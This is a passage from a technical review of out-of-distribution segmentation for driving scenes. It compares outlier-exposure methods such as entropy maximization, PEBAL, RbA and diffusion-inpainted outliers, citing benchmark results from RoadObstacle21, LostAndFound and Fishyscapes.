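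*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2, a general segmentation model prompted with points and boxes, to outline the road without using the Cityscapes classes. Three points near the bottom of the image mark road, two near the top mark background, and a box covers the lower 70%. If $\ell$ is SAM 2's logit for road at a pixel, the anomaly score is $1-1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, which is high where SAM 2 predicts with high confidence that there is no road.

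Manhole covers and lane markings also get high scores, so a second model estimates depth from the single image. The method keeps a flagged region only if its depth differs enough from that of the ring of road around it. Varghese and colleagues report strong performance on road-centred benchmarks. They note that the fixed points assume a typical forward-facing camera, and that an obstacle close to the car can cover a point meant to fall on the road. Since the score only separates road from everything else, a pedestrian would probably score as high as a lost tyre. The method therefore suits obstacle segmentation better than the search for unknown classes.

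### Whether pretraining counts as extra data

Reichard and colleagues compare Clipomaly with methods that use no outlier data. They argue that the model received no images labelled as anomalies, and that any information about unknown objects comes indirectly from pretraining, which did not involve segmentation. They are right by the usual definition of outlier exposure.

Under this definition, a detector that trains on a few hundred pasted objects uses outlier data, but a detector that uses CLIP does not. This is odd, because CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, which almost certainly show more kinds of animals, furniture and debris than any set of pasted objects. A dog on the road is not on the list of 19 classes, but it is hardly an unknown object for CLIP. The tagging model in Clipomaly also names the object.

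It may not matter to a carmaker whether the pretraining data included the objects a detector later has to find. Someone else has already paid for the pretraining, and a detector that recognises a sofa is useful either way. It matters more for interpreting benchmarks, because a high score on photographs of familiar animals is weak evidence that the same detector would detect an object rare even on the internet.

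Ordinary backbones raise the same issue to a lesser degree, because developers usually pretrain them on ImageNet, a labelled collection with many animals and household objects. "No outlier data" therefore describes only the last stage of training, and pretraining may have included such objects. Since changing the backbone alone can move RbA from 21.6% to 78.5% on RoadAnomaly, a more compute-intensive method has shown a gain over a simple score only if both use the same pretrained network.

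## Outlier exposure: training on borrowed objects

Post-hoc scores rely on the network's untrained tendency to be less confident on unknown objects. Outlier exposure teaches this behaviour directly by fine-tuning the network on proxy outliers with a loss that penalises confident labels on them.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the approach its name and general form. They worked with classifiers that assign one label to a whole image or text. To the usual loss $\mathcal L$ on normal data they add a second loss on outliers, with a weight $\lambda$:

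$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\big]$$

If the anomaly score comes from the maximum softmax probability, the second loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the training outliers came from a set of 80 million web images, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with $\lambda=0.5$ raised AP from 59.2% to 90.5% and lowered FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over several sets of outliers not used in training. The improvement can extend to outliers quite different from the training ones. A classifier for house numbers, trained with only natural photographs as outliers, could then detect emojis and letters of the alphabet.

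In those tests the outlier fills the whole picture. A lost tyre may cover only a few hundred pixels, with normal street all around it. For segmentation, the procedure usually looks like this:

1. Choose a large general-purpose dataset, such as ImageNet or COCO, and preferably discard the images that show known classes.
2. Mix whole photographs from it into the training set, or cut out objects and paste them into street scenes.
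3. Keep the ordinary loss on street pixels and add a second loss on the outlier pixels.
4. Fine-tune an already trained segmentation network, or part of it, for a few epochs.
5. Score each test pixel, often with entropy, energy or another post-hoc formula.

Shoeb and colleagues question whether outliers are still out-of-distribution once a network has trained on them. They also worry that, in practice, the network may overfit to the objects it has seen and miss new ones. They note that papers use different outlier datasets and that few have studied how much this choice matters.

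### An outlier head, and a class for void pixels

Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues in Zagreb applied the idea to street scenes a few months before the paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. In *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018), they trained a separate network to classify pixels as street scene or not, using street datasets for the first class and ImageNet for the second. They chose a separate network to avoid false alarms at the borders between ordinary classes, because a pixel that could be either road or sidewalk still clearly belongs to a street scene.

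They labelled every ImageNet pixel as an outlier, although many of the photographs show cars, people or buildings. To limit the effect of these wrong labels, they trained on street pixels as often as on ImageNet pixels. About ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of car, so cars appear in roughly one in a hundred of its images, but in almost every street image. The network therefore sees far more cars labelled as normal than as outliers.

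Running a second full network takes a lot of computation, so the group soon merged the two. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which one feature extractor feeds two small output modules, or heads. The first head predicts the 19 classes and trains only on street pixels. The second, the outlier head, predicts the probability that a pixel is an outlier and trains on both street and outlier pixels. Where that probability exceeds a threshold, the model replaces the class label with "unknown".

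Pasting ImageNet crops into street images turned out to be essential. In *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) recall that their early models, trained on whole street images and whole ImageNet photographs, worked very well on test images that were entirely normal or entirely foreign, but poorly on images that mixed the two. The group then shrank rectangular crops around ImageNet objects to 5% of the street image and pasted them in at random positions. They later got the best results with sizes drawn at random between 0.1% and 10%.

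The 2019 paper also compares the outlier head with three other ways of using the same pasted outliers. All the models were trained on Vistas, a street dataset larger than Cityscapes. The test images come from WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes, with animals from Pascal VOC pasted in.

| Training | AP on pasted animals | mIoU on WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum softmax | 6.0% | 49.1% |
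| Outliers as a 20th class | 33.6% | 45.6% |
| Equal class probabilities on outliers | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Separate outlier head | 46.8% | 47.4% |
| 19 independent yes-or-no outputs | 57.3% | 42.7% |

All four versions trained with outliers score far higher than the one trained without them. Their ranking is less certain, because the backbone matters about as much as the way the outliers enter the loss. The outlier head scores 46.8% with DenseNet-169, 36.9% with DenseNet-201 and 56.2% with ResNet-50. Bevandić and colleagues preferred the outlier head to the yes-or-no outputs because it preserved more segmentation accuracy. They also observed that the single-head version with equal class probabilities produced many false alarms along the borders between classes.

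The outlier head did much worse on real objects than on pasted ones. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists scores from the hidden Fishyscapes test sets. The outlier head reached an AP of 96.8% on Static, where the objects are pasted in, but only 31.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where standardized max logits reached 31.1% without any outlier data. Part of the gap comes from object size, because the outlier head is strongest on large outliers and the real obstacles are small. Bevandić and colleagues got their best results on small obstacles by combining the head with maximum softmax. The head may also have learned to detect pasting.

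The void classifier needs no borrowed objects because it adds a class for the void pixels of Cityscapes. It uses the probability of that class as the anomaly score. In the same list, it has an AP of 10.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and 45.0% on Static. Entropy from an unchanged network gets 2.9% and 15.4%, so the void pixels help, but standardized max logits score higher than the void classifier on both datasets. Bevandić and colleagues had decided against using void pixels because many of them show known classes.

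### Entropy maximization

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, use a single head and no extra class. They also rejected void pixels, which they found too uniform and too specific to Cityscapes, and trained on COCO instead. Their loss is a weighted average of two terms:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{D_{\text{in}}}[\ell_{\text{in}}]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{D_{\text{out}}}[\ell_{\text{out}}],$$
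$$\ell_{\text{in}}=-\log p_y,\qquad \ell_{\text{out}}=-\frac{1}{19}\sum_{c=1}^{19}\log p_c.$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy for a pixel of class $y$. The second averages the same expression over all 19 classes, as if each were equally correct.

The outlier loss is smallest when all probabilities are equal. The proof takes one line. The function $-\log$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of its values is at least its value at the average, and the average of 19 probabilities that sum to one is always $1/19$:

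$$\ell_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{19}\sum_{c}(-\log p_c)\;\ge\;-\log\Big(\frac{1}{19}\sum_c p_c\Big)=\log 19\approx 2.94$$

The two sides are equal only if every $p_c$ is $1/19$. Softmax entropy is also highest there, which gives the method its name.

If the network gives an outlier pixel a probability of 0.99 for person and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 18 classes, the loss is about 7.10 and the entropy about 0.08. If the probability for person falls to 0.50, with the rest still split evenly, the loss drops to 3.43 and the entropy rises to 2.14. Both are 2.94 when all 19 classes are equally probable. The loss changes fastest where the network is most confident, which helps with objects like the tiger labelled "person".

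The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c-1/19$. In the first case it is 0.94 for person and −0.05 for each of the other 18 classes, so a training step lowers the logit for person and slightly raises the others. The derivatives are all zero once the logits are equal, whether they are high or low. Entropy maximization therefore reduces the differences between an unknown object's logits but doesn't require the logits to be small. Two later methods, PEBAL and RbA, use losses that do require small logits.

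Chan and colleagues started with a DeepLabv3+ network with a WideResNet38 backbone, pretrained on Cityscapes. They removed every COCO image that shows a Cityscapes class or measures less than 480 pixels on a side, which left 46,751. In each epoch, they added 297 of these images, picked at random, to the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. They did not paste COCO objects into the street scenes. They trained for four epochs on square crops of 480 pixels, with $\lambda=0.9$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They therefore used at most 1,188 outlier images, about 2.5% of those available.

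On the original LostAndFound test set, this raised the AP of the entropy score from 46% to 76% and cut FPR95 from 35% to 9%. On the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static, AP rose from 28% to 81% and FPR95 fell from 18% to 5%. With DualGCN, a weaker network, AP on the real obstacles of LostAndFound rose less, from 36% to 51%, and mIoU fell by four points, compared with one point for DeepLabv3+.

The LostAndFound result is the stronger evidence because its obstacles are real, but entropy is not the best baseline. Tian and colleagues compared several methods on that test set with the same backbone. Energy without any outlier training reached an AP of 66.4%, and entropy maximization reached 71.2%, a gain of about five points instead of thirty. FPR95 still fell from 15.7% to 6.0%, so the main benefit in that comparison is fewer false alarms.

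Runtas and Petković (2024), in *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, independently reran the experiment with the same network and settings but reproduced only part of the original result. On LostAndFound they reached an AP of 75%, close to the published value, but an FPR95 of 15% instead of 9%. On Static their AP was 64%, well short of the published 81%. These figures come from the best of many training runs, so a typical run probably does worse. The two researchers also found that the choice of COCO images strongly affects the results.

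### Removing false detections with a meta classifier

Raising the entropy of outliers also raises it in some normal regions. With the threshold at half the maximum entropy, Chan and colleagues counted 809 false detections on LostAndFound before outlier training and 1,215 afterwards, while missed objects fell from 662 to 415. They added a second step, meta classification, to separate the real detections from the false ones.

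The step first groups the flagged pixels into connected regions. For each region, it computes numbers from the softmax output, such as the mean and variance of the entropy, the gap between the two most probable classes, the region's size, and the ratio of its interior to its boundary. A logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the region touches a real unknown object, and the system deletes the regions that it predicts do not. For instance, a ragged strip of moderate entropy along a kerb may have quite different values from a compact patch of high entropy on a box. The calculation adds almost no computing time.

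Chan and colleagues report that the two steps together reduce detection errors by 52%, from 1,242 for the original network without a meta classifier to 598 for the fine-tuned network with one. An error is either a false region or a missed object, and a single correctly flagged pixel is enough for an object to count as found. Chan and colleagues also report results for each step alone. The table gives each result at the threshold with the best F1 score, excluding thresholds below 0.3, which they ruled out for marking too many known objects as unknown.

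| Network | Meta classifier | Threshold | False detections | Missed objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Fine-tuned on outliers | no | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Original | yes | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Fine-tuned on outliers | yes | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The meta classifier alone removes 43% of the errors, and outlier training alone removes 24%. When added to the meta classifier, outlier training cuts the remaining errors by 16%, entirely by reducing false detections. Chan and colleagues stress that their method reduces the number of overlooked objects by 70%, from 1,084 to 308, but the original network with a meta classifier misses only 302. The drop in missed objects comes from the lower threshold, which is practical because the meta classifier deletes thousands of false regions.

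The meta classifier needs labelled examples of real and false detections. Chan and colleagues took them from the LostAndFound test set itself, an advantage a car would not have. They trained on all regions but one and tested on the one left out. Many images in that dataset are neighbouring frames of the same obstacle, so the training examples probably included near-copies of the test region. The 43% may therefore be too optimistic for a new road.

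Runtas and Petković replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network of 17,176 parameters. At a threshold of 0.7, the network separated real from false detections with an AP of 84.2%. The logistic regression reached 68.2% in their rerun and 71.9% in the original paper. They trained and tested the network on the same LostAndFound regions, so the same caution applies.

### PEBAL: abstention with an energy-based penalty

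Tian and colleagues object that maximizing entropy on outliers can make a network less certain about everything, and they show examples where a network trained this way gives trees and bushes high anomaly scores. They also object to training on whole COCO photographs. An image that contains only outlier pixels doesn't show the network an unknown object in a normal setting, and they say it makes training unstable.

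Their method, pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning (PEBAL), pastes objects instead. It cuts them out of COCO along their outlines, so the network doesn't see the rectangular patches that the outlier head trained on. It also gives the network a 20th output, through which it can abstain from choosing a known class. For a pixel of class $y$, the abstention loss is

$$\ell_{\text{abst}}=-\log\Big(p_y+\frac{p_{20}}{a}\Big),\qquad a=s_{\text{E}}^2,$$

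where $s_{\text{E}}$ is the energy score, computed from the 19 known classes. (Tian and colleagues print logits in place of the probabilities, but logits can be negative, which would leave the logarithm undefined.) If the network puts all its probability on abstaining, the loss is $\log a$. For the clear road pixel in the earlier example, with an energy of −12.01, $a$ is 144 and abstaining costs 4.97. For the pixel with all logits 8 lower and an energy of −4.01, $a$ is 16 and abstaining costs 2.78. Abstaining is thus cheaper where the energy is already suspicious. Earlier abstention methods used one fixed value of $a$ for every input.

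A second loss shapes the energy itself:

$$\ell_{\text{normal}}=\max(0,\,s_{\text{E}}+12)^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{outlier}}=\max(0,\,-6-s_{\text{E}})^2$$

Normal pixels add nothing to the loss when their energy is below −12, and outlier pixels add nothing when theirs is above −6. An outlier pixel with an energy of −10 adds 16, and this penalty falls as the pixel's logits shrink. Entropy maximization does not constrain the size of the logits in this way. Two smaller terms encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar energies and discourage large values overall. At test time the anomaly score is the slightly blurred energy, so the abstention output affects the score only through training.

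PEBAL trains only the final classification block, which has 1.3 million parameters, for 20 epochs. Tian and colleagues tested the method's parts one by one on LostAndFound. All rows below use a WideResNet38 backbone, and all except the first use pasted COCO objects.

| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None, energy score | 66.4% | 15.7% |
| 20th class and entropy maximization | 69.0% | 8.0% |
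| Energy loss only | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Energy loss and abstention with an energy-based penalty | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| The same with the two smaller terms | 78.3% | 0.8% |

The simplest form of outlier training halves the false positive rate but adds less than three points of AP. Most of the further improvement comes from the abstention loss and from tying its penalty to the energy, so here the loss design matters at least as much as training on outliers.

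PEBAL did less well on unfamiliar roads. Its AP on RoadAnomaly was 45.1% with this backbone, and Tian and colleagues concede that it is less effective there. On RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 5.0% and an FPR95 of 12.7% for PEBAL, compared with 15.7% and 16.6% for maximum softmax, which uses no outliers. The limits of −12 and −6 may be part of the problem, because training enforces them only on Cityscapes images. Standardized max logits have a similar weakness. Entropy maximization, combined with the meta classifier, does much better on RoadObstacle21, with an AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.75%. DenseHybrid, which combines outlier training with a density model, reaches 87.1% and 0.24%.

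### Residual pattern learning: a side block on a frozen network

Fine-tuning for outliers also changes how the network labels cars and pedestrians. *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by freezing the trained segmentation network and training an added block beside it. The block produces a correction, or residual, to the network's features. The method computes the anomaly score from the corrected features and the class labels from the original ones. The block must learn a correction that makes predictions uncertain at outlier pixels but barely changes them at normal ones.

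The group, which includes several of PEBAL's authors, illustrates residual pattern learning with a few street images. PEBAL misses the unknown object in one image and flags normal areas in three others, while residual pattern learning finds every unknown object without false alarms. The images show the kind of error the method is meant to correct, but the group chose them, so they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

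UEM, another detector with a similar design, provides better evidence for leaving the segmentation network unchanged. It trains an external module on proxy outliers and preserves the original network's accuracy on known classes. Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 94.4% and an FPR95 of 0.10% for it on RoadObstacle21, close to the best fine-tuned networks. A good detector evidently doesn't require changes to the segmentation network, although UEM also benefits from features of large pretrained models.

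### Outlier training for Mask2Former

Mask2Former's class scores do not have to sum to one, so an outlier loss can lower all 19 at once. Nayal and colleagues fine-tune the model this way on proxy outliers, which raises RbA towards zero, its maximum.

Shoeb and colleagues report that this raised RbA's AP on RoadObstacle21 from 87.9% to 95.1%. The drop in FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08% matters more in practice. Given the dataset's pixel shares, it raises the proportion of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle from about 8% to nearly 80%. Nayal and colleagues state that the fine-tuning does not harm segmentation of the known classes, but Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points of mIoU in their own experiments.

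Three other methods change Mask2Former more deeply. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) introduced one of them, *Mask2Anomaly*. In the standard network, each object query attends mainly to the region its current mask covers. Mask2Anomaly instead uses a global mask attention that covers both foreground and background without slowing the network down, according to *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025). It also adds a contrastive loss that pushes the scores of known masks and outlier masks apart during training, and a refinement step that removes false positives afterwards.

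EAM uses Mask2Former's existing "void" class. Its outlier loss trains all masks to avoid the proxy outliers, and its anomaly score combines region-level and pixel-level scores. UNO builds on EAM. As Shoeb and colleagues describe it, UNO adds an object query that learns to represent the outliers, and its final score combines the void score with this query's score. A pixel can therefore count as unknown because it resembles the training outliers or, even without that resemblance, because it fits no known class.

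The table shows the results that Shoeb and colleagues list for RoadObstacle21.

| Method | Proxy outliers | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | no | 87.9% | 3.33% | 50.4% |
| RbA | yes | 95.1% | 0.08% | 57.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 93.2% | 0.20% | 68.2% |
| EAM | yes | 92.9% | 0.52% | 75.6% |
| UNO | yes | 93.2% | 0.16% | 77.7% |
| Entropy maximization with meta classifier | yes | 85.1% | 0.75% | 48.5% |

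Only the two RbA rows come close to an ablation. The others differ in backbone and training details as well as in their losses, so the two-point AP difference between EAM and RbA means little. The differences in component F1, which scores objects instead of pixels, are too large to dismiss. RbA has the highest AP, but its component F1 is 20 points below UNO's. Its flagged regions cover the obstacles less completely, with an average sIoU of 53% compared with 71% for UNO, and more of the flagged area is false positive. UNO is probably more useful for planning that depends on where an obstacle begins and ends, despite its lower AP.

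The advantage of Mask2Former also depends on the test set. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, where the roads resemble those in Cityscapes and most obstacles are small, RbA with outliers reaches an AP of 79.3%, hardly more than the 77.9% that entropy maximization reaches on its older network. RbA's FPR95 there is 22.6%, more than twice entropy maximization's 9.7%.

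## Which outliers to train on

The methods in the last section use different losses, but most apply them to the same objects, usually taken from COCO. Ideally, the network learns from these objects what a foreign object on a road looks like in general. But it could instead learn the look of COCO's animals and furniture, and then miss a lost exhaust pipe. It could also learn to detect image edits, for instance from a hard edge or the wrong lighting, which would be useless on a real road.

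These possibilities would lead to different test results. If the network has learned a general idea of foreign objects, it should still work when the test objects share no classes with the training outliers. If it has learned particular classes, removing those classes from training should lower its performance. If it has learned to spot the traces left by pasting, it should do well on pasted test objects and poorly on real ones.

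### Known outliers and new objects

Shoeb and colleagues ask whether training outliers are still unknown, because training changes the kind of uncertainty the network has about them. Before outlier training, the network lacks knowledge about suitcases, for example. Training on suitcases as outliers teaches it that they fit all 19 classes equally badly, so entropy becomes a more reliable score for them. This does not necessarily make entropy more reliable for objects missing from the outlier data, such as tree stumps, though Shoeb and colleagues accept that a network might learn a broad notion of "objectness" that covers both.

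Five years earlier, Chan and colleagues had pointed out that their training and test objects come from separate datasets made for different purposes, so the network had seen none of the test objects in training. They call pylons, inflated plastic bags and styrofoam true unknowns, but note that the dogs in the test data share visual features with the cats in COCO.

The overlap is probably larger than this remark suggests. COCO has a dog class, and the filter that Chan and colleagues describe removes only images that show a Cityscapes class or are too small, so dogs should still be in the training pool. COCO's 80 classes include all twelve of the Pascal classes pasted into Fishyscapes Static. Using separate datasets therefore ensures new photographs, but not necessarily new kinds of object.

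Using separate datasets is a better safeguard for LostAndFound, because its obstacles include crates, pallets, bumpers, tyres and pylons, none of which is a COCO class. It also has balls and a dog, which are COCO classes. Training on COCO closed 56% of the distance to a perfect AP on LostAndFound, compared with 74% on the public images of Static. The larger gain on Static is consistent with the overlap in classes, but the two sets also differ in object size, and the Static figure comes from only 30 images. The gain on LostAndFound is better evidence that the network can detect objects unlike those it trained on.

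### Void pixels, COCO and other sources

Training on the void pixels of Cityscapes requires no second dataset, and these pixels show objects that occur in streets. Chan and colleagues tried them before they turned to COCO. They fine-tuned the same DeepLabv3+ network with the same entropy loss, and chose the training length and outlier weight that worked best for void pixels (eight epochs and 0.05, compared with four epochs and 0.9 for COCO).

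Training on void pixels made the network clearly better at finding unlabelled objects in Cityscapes validation images, but its AP on LostAndFound fell from 46% to 17%. Entropy rose on the obstacles, but also on many normal pixels, which far outnumber obstacle pixels. Training on COCO images instead raised AP to 76%, so the choice of outliers changed AP by 59 points. Void pixels did help the void classifier, which has a different design, but not enough to match standardized max logits.

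It is harder to tell which external dataset works best, because methods that train on ImageNet, COCO or ADE20K (another general-purpose collection) also differ in their networks and losses. Runtas and Petković found that results also depended strongly on which COCO images they used, so a gap of a few points between two datasets could come from the particular images selected.

There is slightly more evidence on whether to train on whole pictures or cut-out objects. Bevandić and colleagues found that training on whole ImageNet photographs worked poorly on test images that contained both a street scene and a foreign object. Results from Tian and colleagues suggest a smaller difference. On LostAndFound, entropy maximization reached an AP of 71.2% with whole COCO photographs and 69.0% with pasted objects, though the version with pasted objects also had a 20th class.

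A related experiment by de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, varied only the inserted pictures. They trained Cityscapes networks to recognize six animal classes from computer-generated pictures, inserted into street scenes either whole or cropped to the animal. On street scenes with added animals, cropping gave a higher mIoU for all three networks, for example 81.5% compared with 73.2% for DeepLabv3+. On ordinary photographs of animals, the whole pictures worked as well or better for two of the three. Cropping therefore seems to help mainly when the test object is also surrounded by street, as it would be when seen from a car.

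### Why Fishyscapes Static is an easy test

Blum and colleagues made the test images of Static by pasting foreign objects into Cityscapes images, which is roughly how most recent methods make their training images. The training and test images therefore show the same streets and the same classes of object, and they have similar flaws, such as sharp outlines or light from the wrong side. A network that responds to any of these can score well on Static without being able to find a real obstacle.

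This would explain why the outlier head of Bevandić and colleagues did so much better on Static than on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. But the real obstacles in Lost and Found are also smaller and make up a smaller share of the pixels, and that smaller share lowers AP even for an equally good detector. To find out how much a detector depends on pasting, one would have to train it on the same classes without pasting them.

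### Objects drawn into the scene by diffusion models

de Jorge and colleagues ran such an experiment. They used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, to draw objects directly into street images. This is called inpainting, because the model fills in only a chosen part of an existing picture. Their procedure, Placing Objects in Context (POC), has four steps:

1. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts finds "the road", and the program picks a region of random size and position on it.
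2. Stable Diffusion fills the region in response to a prompt such as "A good photo of a cat".
3. The segmentation model looks for the cat and outlines it. If it finds none, the program discards the image.
4. The program blends the new object into the original photograph with a soft edge, which keeps some of its shadow and undoes unwanted changes elsewhere, for example to lane markings.

The generated objects tend to match the lighting of the scene, even at night. Their size is only partly realistic, because the model tends to fill the region it is given, although it does make a bird smaller than a rubbish bin in the same region. Placing objects on the road instead of at random helps less than one might expect. People who compared the two preferred the road version 43% of the time and the random version 18%, with no clear preference in the rest.

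The researchers then fine-tuned three existing detectors with their original code and settings, changing only the outlier data. They used pasted COCO objects, objects from the same COCO classes generated with POC, or POC-generated objects from 25 other classes plausibly found in a street, such as wild animals and rubbish bags. The table gives the AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the obstacles are real.

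| Detector | No outliers | COCO, pasted | COCO classes, drawn | 25 street classes, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 36.8% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| Residual pattern learning | 1.6% | 58.4% | 69.2% | 74.2% |
| RbA | 61.0% | 70.9% | 78.9% | 76.7% |

Drawing the objects instead of pasting them, with the classes unchanged, adds 8 to 11 points for every detector. POC changes the lighting, edges, size and position of the objects at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. For two of the three detectors, going from no outliers to pasted ones changes the score much more than going from pasted to drawn ones.

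The results on Static, where the objects are pasted in, are more surprising, because two detectors did better there after training on drawn objects than on pasted ones. Residual pattern learning reached an AP of 95.1% with drawn objects and 89.6% with pasted ones, and RbA reached 77.6% and 72.2%. If the detectors mainly learned the traces of pasting, training on pasted objects should have worked better. In the reverse test, on Cityscapes images with drawn objects, Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 93.9% after training on pasted objects, close to the 94.7% it had after training on drawn ones. Pasting traces may still contribute to high scores on Static, but they are unlikely to be the main thing these detectors learn.

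Generated objects have artifacts of their own. De Jorge and colleagues therefore also generated cars and people in their test images, a precaution they took from Fishyscapes, so that a detector could not do well just by separating generated pixels from photographed ones. The experiment with six animal classes gives some idea of how well generated objects can replace real ones in training. Segmenter, a transformer network, reached an mIoU of 92.4% on photographs of real animals when trained only on generated ones, compared with 94.8% when trained on real photographs. DeepLabv3+ reached only 30.4%, compared with 80.6%. It also transferred poorly to Pascal photographs of cars and people when trained on plain Cityscapes, so its low score is probably due more to the network than to the generated animals.

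Drawn objects don't improve results on every test set. On RoadAnomaly21, the AP of residual pattern learning fell from 78.3% with pasted COCO objects to 68.0% with drawn ones, and its FPR95 rose from 18.1% to 46.8%. With the 25 street classes, AP was almost unchanged at 78.2%, but FPR95 still rose to 26.9%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that realistic outliers help less when the whole scene looks unlike Cityscapes. The evidence may also be weak. The scores they list for RbA on the SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks differ from its scores on the hidden test images, so they probably used the public validation images, of which RoadAnomaly21 has only ten.

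The same experiment tests whether it helps to train on the same classes that appear as unknown objects in the test images. The 25 street classes are exactly the unknown classes in the test images, which de Jorge and colleagues made by drawing objects into three street datasets. For residual pattern learning and Mask2Anomaly, training on the street classes did better than training on the COCO classes in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three, despite the exact match. De Jorge and colleagues think the greater number of COCO classes may have made up for the poorer match.

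Newer image generators do not necessarily produce better outliers. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) used Stable Diffusion to make pictures with objects that do not belong in them, because stronger models such as Flux and Qwen Image were worse at this. The stronger models produce more faithful pictures of objects that fit the scene, but they are less able to draw one that doesn't, and they give less control over where it goes. Training a road-obstacle detector requires small objects that do not belong in the scene, but the standard procedure often fails on small objects, so the program has to enlarge the area, draw the object and shrink the result.

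### Outliers defined in words

Pasting takes little computation but is limited to the objects in a dataset, while generating pictures takes a lot of computation. Song and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation*, try to get more variety from language. They draw 10,000 words at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, and use CLIP's text encoder to compare each with the names of the known classes. They select outlier words from the 5% least similar to a known class, sort them into 50 groups by distance, and average the text features in each group. The method uses these averages to learn 50 prompts, which act as extra object queries in a Mask2Former network.

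A further step adds random noise to the features of outlier regions in half of the training steps, so that the later layers receive slightly different features for the same pasted object. The words don't come with pictures, however, and the network still needs pixels labelled as unknown, so Song and Lee paste COCO objects into Cityscapes as well.

The full method reached an AP of 99.0% on Static and 69.7% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where its FPR95 was 15.0%. It did well on real photographs in RoadAnomaly21, with an AP of 93.9%, but this could be due to the CLIP backbone as much as to the words.

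Song and Lee also tested the parts of the method separately. Without the word groups or the noise, AP was 92.2%. The word prompts raised it to 99.0%, and the noise to 99.3%. They say this analysis used Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but the scores match their results on Static, so the test objects were almost certainly pasted into the images. AP hardly changed with the number of groups, from 98.95% with one group to 99.03% with 50. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that outliers at many different distances from the known classes are useful, though scores so close to 100% left little room to show a benefit.

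### Synthetic outliers for object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a class. It doesn't have to label every pixel, so it may produce no output for an unknown object. Many methods for detecting unknown objects score only the boxes the detector has already proposed, so they can't recover an object it missed.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze et al., 2026) instead trains the detector to draw boxes around unknown objects, using one additional class. ChatGPT was asked for objects that would be unusual in a street and listed 90, mostly animals and household items. Stable Diffusion drew these objects into street photographs, on free road or in place of a known object. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in a text prompt, checked the results and supplied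 exact boxes. The main training set has 10,702 images with 15,604 such outliers.

The method, SynOE-OD, was tested on OoDIS, a benchmark that scores each unknown object separately. AP here is calculated for boxes and averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, so the values are not comparable with the pixel-based AP used so far. The best versions reached 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The strongest earlier method, which prompts Grounding DINO without further training, reached 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%. SynOE-OD scored lowest on RoadAnomaly, which includes whole flocks of sheep, whereas the training images contain at most three outliers each.

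Of the 90 classes, 20 also occur in the test sets. Nine are road debris, such as tyres and styrofoam, and eleven are animals. Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 from one version of the training images. As a control, they removed 20 classes that occur in none of the test sets, such as lamps and printers, from another version. Both versions lost about the same number of outliers. The table shows AP for DINO-DETR, a detector without text input, and for a fine-tuned Grounding DINO.

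| Outlier classes in training | DINO-DETR, RoadObstacle | DINO-DETR, LostAndFound | Grounding DINO, RoadAnomaly | Grounding DINO, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 48.7% | 32.0% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Without the 20 in the test sets | 47.2% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| Without 20 others | 48.3% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 25.1% |

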